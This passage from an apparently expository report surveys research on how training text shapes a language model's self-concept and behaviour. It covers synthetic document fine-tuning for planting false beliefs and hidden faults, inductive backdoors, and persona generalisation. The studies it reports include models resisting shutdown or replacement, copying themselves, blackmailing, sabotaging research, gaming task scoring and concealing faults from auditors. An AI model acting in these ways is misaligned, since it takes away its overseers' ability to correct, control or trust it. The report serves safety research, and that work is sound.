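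The most recent of these experiments used longer documents and newer models. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, wrote 1,000 documents averaging about 450 words on each of three fictitious characters, and mixed them with an equal amount of web text. Each character had two traits. Ducky, for example, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on the documents, then asked the models questions that would bring out the traits without naming the character.

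The documents alone had almost no visible effect, and the second trait of each character never appeared. The researchers then trained the models on 1,000 examples of the first trait only, such as explaining science like a rubber duck. The second trait then appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. Models trained on the same examples but not the documents never showed it.

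Even without further training, Qwen displayed the second trait in 45% to 56% of answers when a system prompt, the standing instruction given to an assistant, told it to display the first. The effect was also fairly specific, since the second trait appeared in at most 10% of answers after training on a similar trait that the documents did not describe, such as explaining science like a schoolteacher.

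Hahm and colleagues then added 1,000 documents per character that linked the second trait to a third, without mentioning the first. After training on the first trait, Qwen now showed the third in 64% to 100% of answers. A developer who searched the corpus for the source of the third trait would find no document that linked it to the first.

The documents may explain part of this pattern. For two of the three characters, the instructions for writing them specified that ordinary AI assistants lack the character's traits. A model trained on these documents could therefore learn to show the traits only when something suggested that it was not an ordinary assistant. For one character, the instructions also specified that anyone who prefers a different animal prefers a different tree, which is close to what the researchers found when they trained the model on a different animal. They have not tested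 whether such links form in a realistic pretraining mixture.

Narrow training can bring out a broader character in a model even when nobody has deliberately trained it to have one. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to act in other ways as if it belonged to that century.

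None of these newer studies repeated the original test of whether a model acts on a named chatbot's description, so there is no newer figure to compare with GPT-3's 17%. They do suggest that a model can store a description without showing it, then act on it once something identifies the model with the character described. For GPT-3 that cue was Pangolin's name in the prompt, and for Qwen it was one of the character's habits. The three hundred pages give no name and describe only "AI systems", so whether they affect the assistant depends on whether it applies that term to itself.

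## How a model comes to treat a description as its own

To apply the term "AI systems" to itself, a model needs self-locating knowledge, which is Berglund and colleagues' term for knowing which of the things one has read about is oneself. If amnesia made Brad Pitt forget who he was, reading ten more articles about Brad Pitt would not help him unless one of them let him recognise himself.

Pretraining does not reward a model for accurate statements about itself. Berglund and colleagues judged in 2023 that base models like GPT-3 did not know that they were language models, and were unsure at which stage of training later models would learn this. Post-training rewards accurate self-descriptions, but pretraining alone might teach a model what it is if its picture of the world became detailed enough to include the model itself.

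A model can come to treat a text as a description of itself in at least four ways. The text can name the model, describe the model's role, or use an assistant's first-person voice. It can also make no mention of the model but provide facts or habits from which the model infers what kind of character it is.

### A shared name

The chatbot experiments relied on a shared name. They worked to some degree in GPT-3 and LLaMA models with no assistant training, because a model can continue a transcript labelled "Pangolin" without having a representation of itself as Pangolin, just as it can write lines for a character in a play.

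A commercial assistant learns its name in post-training or reads it in the system prompt. Descriptions that use that name can then affect the assistant, and using a different name can weaken this effect. This may be why Claude models misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario was not called Claude.

Models often get their own name or maker wrong. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this identity confusion and lists several public cases. Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin, and GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 commercial and open models named the wrong developer at least once. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, and some made more than one false claim. The prompts in that study were meant to extract hidden instructions, so the rate may differ for ordinary questions. *STEMMA* (2026),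 which used adversarial prompts, also found that most false claims named a few prominent companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

Training text is a plausible cause, but none of these studies traced a false claim to particular documents. *Just Ask* infers from its counts that text from the prominent laboratories is common in other companies' fine-tuning data. The Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation when its Spark model appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. The company said it had used a common dataset containing links to OpenAI's site. A company might also have trained its model on another model's answers, or it might have built the model on another company's weights, which would make the model's claim partly right.

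GPT-4's mistake may have a simpler explanation. Most of a model's pretraining text predates the model, so that text describes the model's predecessors. A model could then mistake itself for an older or better-known system and so apply a description of that system to itself. The counts of how often models give a false name don't show whether those models also behave like the system they name.

### A shared role

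Most pretraining text about AI cannot refer to the new model by name, so it can describe the model only as a member of a class, such as "AI systems" or "chatbots". Marks and his colleagues think post-training connects such descriptions to the model by teaching it that the Assistant is an AI. The self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar collected fit this account. Different models described themselves in much the same way, and a model's description of itself predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. This is what one would expect if models answered questions about themselves from general knowledge of AI.

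Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for an internal sign that a model tracks its own role. A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with each message labelled as system, user or assistant. The team put the same neutral passage under each label and compared the model's internal states. In 13 of 25 open models, the state for the assistant's version differed more from the other two than they did from each other. The researchers call this difference a self-index.

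They then asked the models who had written the passage. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the passage had the assistant label and at most 0.07 when it had another. Seven models recognised their own messages in this way, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, this would happen only 0.4% of the time.

To test whether the index caused the recognition, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models. When they replaced its values in an assistant message with those from a user message, the models stopped claiming the message as their own. The opposite edit made the models more likely to claim a user's message, though the size of the effect varied widely. In the models that could reliably play a guessing game, similar edits also changed which player's part the model took, even though the game included no questions about who had written anything.

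The models had not written the passages, so the index records a message's role rather than its author. For these models, "I" seems to mean at least partly "whoever speaks under the assistant label", and a model could apply a description of AI assistants to that speaker. The recognition can be fragile, though. Removing an empty reasoning section that Qwen3.8-27B's chat format adds to earlier assistant messages lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. The experiment also concerned messages within a conversation. It remains untested whether a model with a self-index more readily applies documents about AI to itself.

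Chat training alone does not produce the index, because all 25 models had chat training and 12 had no index. Qwen3.8-27B has one, but two earlier models with the same architecture do not. Li and colleagues suspect that the index develops when training rewards a model for distinguishing its own records from outside input, as in reinforcement learning for agents. If so, an assistant with access to a server, like the one in the invented case, would be more likely to have it than a simple chatbot.

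How closely a described character resembles the assistant may matter too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers used 8,000 web texts to train a model to respond as a "Playful Mentor" in the same way as it did by default. They then trained it, in that character, to game the scoring of its tasks. A measure of how far this habit stayed confined to the character was 18.5 points without the first step and about zero with it. For a character called "Competitor", the figures were 34.6 and 2.0. The study tested trained habits rather than descriptions. If descriptions work similarly, a sober account of an office assistant that delays its shutdown could affect the operator's assistant more than a story about a war machine.

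A base model has no assistant role of its own. A prompt can supply one by opening a dialogue between a user and "an AI assistant", and the model will then probably draw on what it has read about AI assistants. Without assistant training, though, this depends on the prompt, and the model stops doing it when the prompt sets up a different character.

### First-person text in an assistant's voice

The same content can affect a model differently as a web page than as a conversation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. They identified internal features that produced this behaviour in four chat models, then searched a million web documents for text that activated the same features and found stories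 about villains, domination and harmful agency.

Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make the models misbehave, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model had turned it into instructions and responses. The conversion changed both the format and the wording, so Vetter and colleagues cannot tell which caused the difference. The pages were not specifically about AI, and the researchers used them to fine-tune finished chat models rather than adding them to a pretraining corpus. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that three hundred web pages would have as much effect as three hundred conversations.

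Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether changing what a model says about itself changes what it chooses. They noted that a language model's "I" could refer to several things, such as its weights, the process now running, the whole family of related models, its objective or its preferences. For each of these, they wrote 100 questions about identity, reworded each one 11 times, and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer all 1,200 as if "I" meant that thing. The answers stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist. Hao and Ho removed anything that expressed or implied a preference, a value judgement or an intended action, and had another model check the result.

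They fine-tuned five open models on each set and then asked them to approve or reject proposals from a fictional operator. One proposal was to replace the model's parameters and delete every copy of the old ones, while keeping its objective, preferences and memories. In another scenario the operator would shut the model down and give its work either to an identical copy or to an unrelated system. The table shows averages over the five models.

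| What "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end it, in percentage points | Considers an identical copy to be itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | 52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | 27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Objective | 8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
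| Preferences | 24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |

The models resisted different changes depending on what they were trained to identify with. A model trained to identify with its family, for example, became less likely to refuse changes to its weights, objective or preferences. Models trained to identify with their weights usually refused to be replaced by an unrelated system but accepted replacement by a copy with the same weights.

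The training also made the models more likely to approve making a spare copy of themselves. They approved 15% of the time before training and 42% to 53% afterwards, except for the models that identified with a running process, which approved 24% of the time. When asked to configure a successor, the untrained models almost always made it follow the operator. The models that identified with their family, objective or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers.

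None of the training texts stated that ceasing to exist is bad. The models presumably already had some tendency to avoid it, perhaps from their earlier training, and the new texts changed what they counted as ceasing to exist. Removing every statement that AI systems want to survive might therefore not be enough if the training data still includes text about what an AI system is.

The experiment measured choices in hypothetical situations, not actions, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. Before training, one of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, declined to decide on most of the proposals. It reached a decision about its parameters in only 9 of 64 attempts, so the comparison for that model is based on very few answers. The fine-tuning also used only the 1,200 dialogues, whereas the three hundred pages share a corpus with 300 million documents.

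A model may also speak as a character without representing what it says as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers in the voice of each of 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. In tests, the model identified itself as the character in 98% of answers. But the test prompt included an instruction to play the character, and with that prompt the model did so in 100% of answers even without the training, so the 98% is little evidence of what the 300 examples did. The examples did raise the score for how well the model's opinions fit the character, from 59 to 87 out of 100.

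Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the model had come to represent the characters' mistaken beliefs as true. They used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates this from the model's internal state. Training on the 300 examples raised the false beliefs' score by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The model defended these beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. A longer method, which included training on self-descriptions written as the character, raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. A few hundred examples can therefore change how a model speaks while hardly changing what it represents as true. The operator could still have a problem, since an assistant that is only playing an AI that resists shutdown may still disable the script.

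All these experiments used models that already had chat training, including the ones Hao and Ho call base models. A model without chat training would probably treat first-person answers as the words of one more character. Those answers might affect the assistant later if post-training selected a similar character, but these studies did not test that.

### Inference from facts and habits

A model can also take on a character that the training data never names. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small set of questions and answers drawn from the life of Adolf Hitler. Each answer was harmless and not enough on its own to identify him, but the models began to answer as Hitler, including on subjects the training data had not covered.

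*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and 90 such facts. After two passes through the data, the model identified itself as Hitler in 71% of answers to questions about its name, birth and parents. This rose to 99% after five passes.

They also found that a model could adopt the identity without training. An unmodified Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time with about six of the facts in its prompt, and nearly always with 15. With about ten, its score for acceptable answers to five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from 91 to 74.

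Berczi and colleagues explain this as a model weighing up who is speaking. Their proposal is that evidence from training and evidence from the prompt add together:

log-odds of the character = starting log-odds + change from fine-tuning + change from the prompt

Suppose that each fact is three times as likely to come from Hitler as from an ordinary assistant, and that the model starts with odds of 1 to 729 that it is writing as Hitler. Each fact triples the odds, so six facts make them even and ten make them 81 to 1. Identification rises slowly at first and then steeply, as it did in the experiment. If this account is right, contrary evidence should also help less after more training. Putting ordinary assistant answers into the prompt recovered 68% of the lost score after two passes of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five.

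This happens only if the model already knows the character well. Old German city names, Israeli dishes and 19th-century bird names in the prompt produced essentially no change of character, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues needed far fewer examples with the machine from the *Terminator* films, which is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. With one example in the prompt and a cue pointing to the first film, GPT-4.1 answered as the killer about 44% of the time. With a cue pointing to the second, the rate stayed between about 2% and 8%. Filtering most descriptions of dangerous AI out of a corpus might therefore help by making such a character less familiar to the model, as well as by removing direct claims about AI.

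Fine-tuning can work where examples in a prompt fail. Betley and colleagues produced the 19th-century character by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced a related result in the open model Qwen3-14B. After being trained only to answer numbers with city names, the model began to bring up German nationalism.

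The effect of such examples also depends on the other training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that two small open models trained only on outdated bird names seldom adopted the 19th-century character. When the researchers added many examples with current names, the rate rose from at most 10% to more than 70%, though only for prompts that shared a feature with the original examples. The added examples gave the models a contrast from which to learn when the character applied. Text describing well-behaved AI could therefore fail to weaken the effect of the three hundred pages if those pages share a feature that the other text lacks. However, the study used fine-tuning on closely matched examples, and adding unrelated text did not produce the same effect.

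The characters seem to exist in the model before fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a "misaligned persona" feature controls emergent misalignment. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a single feature of this kind in Gemma 3 27B, the model gave harmful answers up to 62% of the time without any harmful training. A small rise in bad answers is weaker evidence of a new character, though. *Position* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave answers that counted as misaligned in 5.9% of cases after training on text about unpopular artistic tastes and 4.5% after training on text about bodily waste, both harmless but unusual material. An experiment on descriptions of AI would therefore need a comparison group trained on equally unusual text about something else.

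Models can also infer a description of themselves from their own behaviour. Betley and colleagues showed this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by training models to behave in particular ways without describing the behaviour to them. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure." *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that one of the smallest possible adjustments to a model's weights was enough to produce this ability, but that the ability was specific to the subject of training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls the ability unreliable.

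Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach the description directly by training four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour better, but the training also changed it, so a prediction that was accurate before training could be wrong afterwards.

A model does not seem to need assistant training to infer a character from facts, because continuing an interview with an unnamed person is ordinary text prediction. A base model might need fewer facts than a chat-trained one, since it has no established assistant character for them to outweigh. But Berczi and colleagues tested only chat-trained models, so the number a base model would need is unknown.

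## Training on synthetic documents about the model

Synthetic document fine-tuning is a standard method for deliberately planting a description in a model. Researchers have one language model write thousands of texts that assert or assume the same claim, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary web pages. Safety researchers use the method to build test models with known faults, and Anthropic uses it to shape Claude's character. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has used it "quite a bit" (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026, *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*). Experiments with the method are the most direct evidence of how much text it takes to change what a model believes or does, but almost all used far more than three hundred pages.

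### How researchers plant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time. One of them was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained 25 copies of a smaller model, each on a different false fact. Both teams followed a recipe that Rowan Wang and others at Anthropic had published in 2025:

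1. Write a context. Several paragraphs describe a world in which the claim is true, with reasons for it and some of its consequences.
2. Extract the key facts. Sutradhar and Roger had Claude list six to ten short facts for each claim.
3. Plan the documents. A model proposes kinds of document, such as news articles and textbook passages. Sutradhar and Roger combined 18 kinds with six registers, three lengths and four ways of using the claim, such as stating it outright or mentioning it in passing.
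4. Write and revise. A model drafts each document, and a second pass removes placeholders, hedging and any hint of the true fact.
5. Train. The target model learns to predict the documents word by word, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
6. Test whether the model believes the claim and acts on it.

Slocum and colleagues also began every document with a short tag that the model was not trained to predict. The tag became a cue for mentioning the claim, so the model could learn it without bringing it up everywhere. Without the tag and the web pages, a model that had learned a false story about a drug's approval was more likely to mention the drug when asked a loosely related question.

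In the last step, they gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered but the prompt did not mention it. For example, the cake model had to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They also told models that their recent training had contained something false, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. The models used most of the claims in their work and defended them when challenged. Models that had only read the claim in their prompt also used it, but often gave it up under pressure.

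The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A model can thus act on a claim in one setting and reject it in another, which is another reason to specify the level of adoption when stating how many documents were needed.

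Slocum and colleagues also tested for belief with a probe, the kind of classifier Sturgeon and colleagues used on their role-playing models. It classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Sturgeon and colleagues had found that training on 300 questions and answers barely changed the output of their probe. The two teams planted different kinds of claims, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a few hundred texts can change what a model says more easily than what it represents as true.

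### What makes the documents work

To find out which features of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set that contradicted the context in places, stated the claim only vaguely, and contained placeholders instead of names. They then had Claude revise the set in several ways, each aimed at a different fault. Making the documents consistent with the context and making them state the claim more directly both helped a great deal, while making them look more realistic helped much less.

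Belief was about equally strong whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

This seems to conflict with the chatbot experiments, in which GPT-3 sided with whichever news source had been right more often. But that training set contained evidence of each source's record, whereas Slocum and colleagues changed only names and affiliations and included no competing set of documents. A model may learn which sources are right without giving any weight to a professor's title. Such a model would discount alarming pages about AI only if the rest of the corpus contained evidence that such pages tend to be wrong, and a corpus with almost no other text about AI could not provide that evidence.

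The variety of the documents affected how widely models applied a claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different instructions Claude followed to write them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the context. Models trained on these paraphrases did as well as the others when asked about the claim directly, but much worse on tasks that required them to work out its consequences. Near-identical documents about shutdown might therefore be enough to make a model say that AI systems resist it, but not to make the model resist when an operator tells it that it will be shut down.

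The plausibility of the claim also mattered. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This predicted how well the training would work, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. An ordinary training corpus contains many stories in which machines refuse to be switched off, so a model trained on one may find it fairly plausible that it would refuse too. It may therefore need fewer documents to adopt that claim than to adopt the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. It is harder to guess how plausible a model trained on a filtered corpus would find the claim about refusing.

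The format of the training texts may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues trained some models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. They trained others on the same texts converted into conversations, in which a user asks a question and the text is the answer. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

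The researchers suggest that a model usually learns facts from documents, whereas a conversation may only teach it that the assistant tends to say such things. Vetter and colleagues, by contrast, found that web pages changed behaviour less reliably than conversations made from them. The two results are compatible if documents are better for teaching facts and conversations for changing how a model answers.

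Kutasov and colleagues also found that imitations of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts worked well, as did open-ended discussions, like a student's report on their country's constitution. Both worked better than texts that presented the model's constitution as a set of instructions. Ordinary commentary about how AI systems behave resembles the more effective styles, and is also the kind of text a filter is most likely to miss.

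### How the effect changes with the dose

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000, models gave the false answer to most direct questions about the more plausible facts. More documents continued to increase belief in the far-fetched facts, and belief on a harder test in which the model read a detailed case for both the true and the false version.

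In these runs, models trained on fewer documents also trained for fewer steps. To separate the two effects, the researchers fixed training at about 5,000 steps of eight documents each and repeated documents from a smaller set. For plausible facts, they could use far fewer distinct documents without weakening belief. But belief in one far-fetched claim fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents 20 times each instead of 40,000 once. A plausible claim therefore seems to need thousands of exposures more than thousands of different texts, and 300 pages read once provide only 300 exposures.

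Berglund and colleagues measured an effect from 300 short descriptions of each chatbot, but GPT-3 had learned nothing about Pangolin beforehand that the descriptions had to overcome. Llama, by contrast, had already learned how hot an oven should be. Text about AI may fall between these cases, since a model has probably learned some expectations about AI systems, but weaker ones than about baking.

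In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of mixing unrelated text into the training documents. They used three small models and three false facts, with 40,000 documents about each fact and between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web pages added. As the web text increased, belief in the false facts weakened in Llama 3.2 1B. It weakened considerably less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B.

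Slocum and colleagues ran a related test with 8,000 documents in a small Qwen model, and belief persisted as they added more web text. Over this range, the number of documents seems to matter more than their share of the mixture, at least for some models. But the range is narrow, since even in the most diluted mixture that Minder and colleagues tried, one document in three was about the false fact.

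They had added the web text to address a side effect of training on a single subject. If every document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by favouring words about cakes in every context, and it continues to do so after training. Minder and colleagues compared models' internal states before and after training, using the first few words of unrelated web pages. They gave the differences to an AI agent that had not been told what the models were trained on. It identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 models, while an agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Adding even one web page for every ten documents made these traces of the subject much weaker, and ordinary chat training left few or none.

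Three hundred pages scattered through a general corpus could not produce this constant bias towards one subject. Some of a model's behaviour after narrow training may depend on that bias, so a number of documents that works in fine-tuning could have less effect in pretraining. However, when the researchers added web text, belief usually weakened much less than the traces of the bias did, which suggests that belief and the bias are largely separate.

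Training on a single false fact can also weaken a model's general ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger found this in their 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents, when they tested them with inventions such as the Ondari River. Part of what looks like belief could therefore be a general readiness to accept things as real. However, words such as "false" and "wrong" still appeared in the models' internal states when they processed false facts they had not been trained on.

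Sutradhar and Roger tried doses as small as one document, but for a different purpose. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact an operator placed in a special part of the prompt, so they trained it on documents about many facts, placing the relevant fact before each document. Then they tested it on new facts. The table shows the results for training on 40 facts.

| Documents per training fact | Goes along with a new fact | Does so without citing the prompt |
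|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

Training on one document per fact had a visible effect, which suggests that the number of different facts matters more than the number of documents about each. With 100 documents per fact, a model trained on 100 facts went along with new facts in 65% of simple questions, and 10,000 facts raised this to 86%. The one-document result does not show that a model can learn a belief from one document, because the model was learning a general habit from 40 documents about different facts, and each test prompt supplied the fact it was supposed to believe.

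Sutradhar and Roger did not claim that their model believed facts about its own situation, such as whether it was being tested. A model that behaves as if such a fact were true might just be going along with what it has read. The same doubt applies to any self-description, because nobody can test a model's belief about itself with a practical task, as they could test a belief about baking.

### Documents about an AI system

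In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used self-descriptions to make models on which researchers could practise finding hidden faults. Each model had one of 14 faults, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and the team tested whether an AI investigator could find it. To plant a fault, they generated 40,000 documents reporting evaluations in which a fictitious AI system called PRISM-4 had shown it. After training on these documents, Llama 3.3 70B showed the fault when prompted to behave as PRISM-4.

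The prompt therefore identified which description applied to the model, as Pangolin's name had done for GPT-3. The three hundred pages would come without such a cue. Sheshadri and colleagues also measured behaviour after training the models to hide their faults, using data that included examples of the faults in action, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the documents. But before that training, the models often admitted their faults when asked directly, so the method could lead models to attribute the faults to themselves as well as exhibit them. Even after that training, models trained on documents admitted their faults more readily than models trained on 3,000 example conversations.

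The method came from a similar exercise that Samuel Marks and others ran in 2025. According to Slocum and colleagues, Marks's team combined synthetic documents with reinforcement learning to give a model quirks that it would not disclose, then asked teams of auditors to find them. Kutasov and colleagues conclude from that study that training a model on some traits of a character it has read about can bring out the character's other traits.

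Hahm and colleagues found the same effect with only 1,000 documents per character. They also produced it without training on any trait, by identifying the change in the model's internal state that corresponded to a character's first trait and adding that change as the model answered. At the best settings, the second trait appeared in 60% to 90% of answers, depending on the character. A thousand documents were therefore enough to link two traits inside the model. The documents had no visible effect on their own, but the researchers sampled only 100 answers for each trait, so they could have missed a weak tendency.

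### Documents and demonstrations together

Developers use the same method to give models good character. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. They did this after pretraining and before training on example conversations.

In the simplest experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on documents about different specs. One spec attributed a liking for certain cheeses to their low price, and the other to their connection with America. Both models were then trained on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first model preferred affordable things in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents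 and conversations together.

The second experiment tested self-preservation. Li and colleagues made the model an email agent at a company, where it learned that it might be replaced and could try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. They wrote a spec that explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec, and then on example conversations, which were single exchanges quite unlike the email scenario.

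| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and conversations | 5% | 7% |

On average, training on documents alone or conversations alone was much less effective than training on both, although conversations alone produced part of the effect in Qwen3-32B. In tests with 1,250 to 80,000 conversations, adding the documents reduced the number of conversations needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the kind of conversation. With enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also reports that chat training instilled traits effectively.

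Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents throughout that comparison, so it does not show whether 4 million would have been enough. It does suggest that the effect of a set of documents depends on the training that follows. In this case the later training agreed with the documents, whereas three hundred pages about resisting shutdown would normally be followed by training on conversations that show the opposite.

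The content of the documents mattered too. Qwen2.5-32B twisted its own safety rules to justify doing harm in 20% of cases after training on a spec that only listed rules, 12% when the spec had more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the reasons for the rules. If harmful descriptions work the same way, a page that explains why an AI would want to avoid shutdown could influence a model more than one that only says it would.

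### Stories about well-behaved AI

Kutasov and colleagues started from an unintended behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes sabotaged cancer research in a fictional test. It did so much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. They attribute this to the model treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In their account, safety training had covered the character called Claude, mostly in ordinary chats, so under another name the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. The name was only part of the cause, though, because misbehaviour was still fairly common under the name Claude.

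To change what a base model expected, researchers trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. The stories were clearly fictional and were not specifically about blackmail or sabotage. The researchers then gave the model some general chat training and compared it with a model that had only the chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the tests.

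This result is directly relevant to the three hundred pages, because the stories were meant to change expectations of AI systems in general as well as of one named character. It also means developers can't assume obvious fiction is harmless. However, the stories all pushed in the direction developers want, and the experiment did not include a matching set about badly behaved AIs.

Larger sets had larger effects. A combination of stories and other documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate series, a varied set of more than 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and blackmail was still falling as the set grew to 350 million tokens. The smaller sets in this series were not random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain some of the effect. Adding about 12,000 stories (about 30 million tokens) in which an AI handled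 its emotions and difficult conversations well reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

Kutasov and colleagues used hundreds of millions of tokens, a large amount of text, to change one kind of behaviour. They were trying to remove that behaviour almost completely, and their training had to counteract whatever the model had already learned about AI from its pretraining corpus. Training a model that has learned little about AI to lapse occasionally could take much less text.

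### A dose that works and the smallest dose that works

The table lists these doses. The token figures for Sutradhar and Roger and for Hahm and colleagues are estimates based on the document lengths they asked for.

| Study | Documents | Tokens | Model | Level reached | How the dose varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | 500 to 40,000 per fact | 0.25 to 20 million | Llama 3.3 70B | Recall and use of a false fact about the world | Four sizes; belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents |
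| Sutradhar and Roger, single-fact models | 10,000 per fact | about 4 million | Qwen3-8B | Recall and use of a false fact about the world | Same for every fact |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 40,000 per fault | – | Llama 3.3 70B | Self-attribution and behaviour, when prompted as PRISM-4 | Same for every fault |
| Hahm and colleagues | 1,000 per character | roughly 0.5 to 1.1 million | Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20B | Behaviour only after a further prompt, intervention or training | Same for every character |
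| Li and colleagues | – | 41 million | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B | Behaviour, together with example conversations | Fixed while the number of conversations varied |
| Kutasov and colleagues, stories | – | 14 million | Claude base model | Behaviour, after general chat training | Larger mixed sets had larger effects |
| Kutasov and colleagues, constitution documents | – | up to 350 million | Claude base model | Recall and behaviour, after general chat training | Several sizes; blackmail still falling at the largest |

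Most of these researchers chose a number of documents because it worked. They wanted a model with a particular belief or fault, and had little reason to look for the smallest set that would produce it, partly because documents are cheap to generate. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 generating 40,000 documents, and would have spent $16 with a cheaper model. The minimum under the same conditions could be close to 40,000 or only a few hundred. The larger figures in the table are therefore upper limits on the minimum, and they are not evidence that smaller amounts are safe.

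Only a failed attempt can indicate that more documents are needed. In the clearest failure, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 500 documents totalling 250,000 tokens, which is close in size to the three hundred pages. This usually did not make the model believe a false claim, even though the documents were consistent, varied and written for that purpose. The result is some evidence that three hundred pages would be too few, but the claims were about the world, and the model had reasons to reject them. The 1,000 documents per character that Hahm and colleagues used are a less clear case, because they produced no visible behaviour by themselves but determined what later training brought out.

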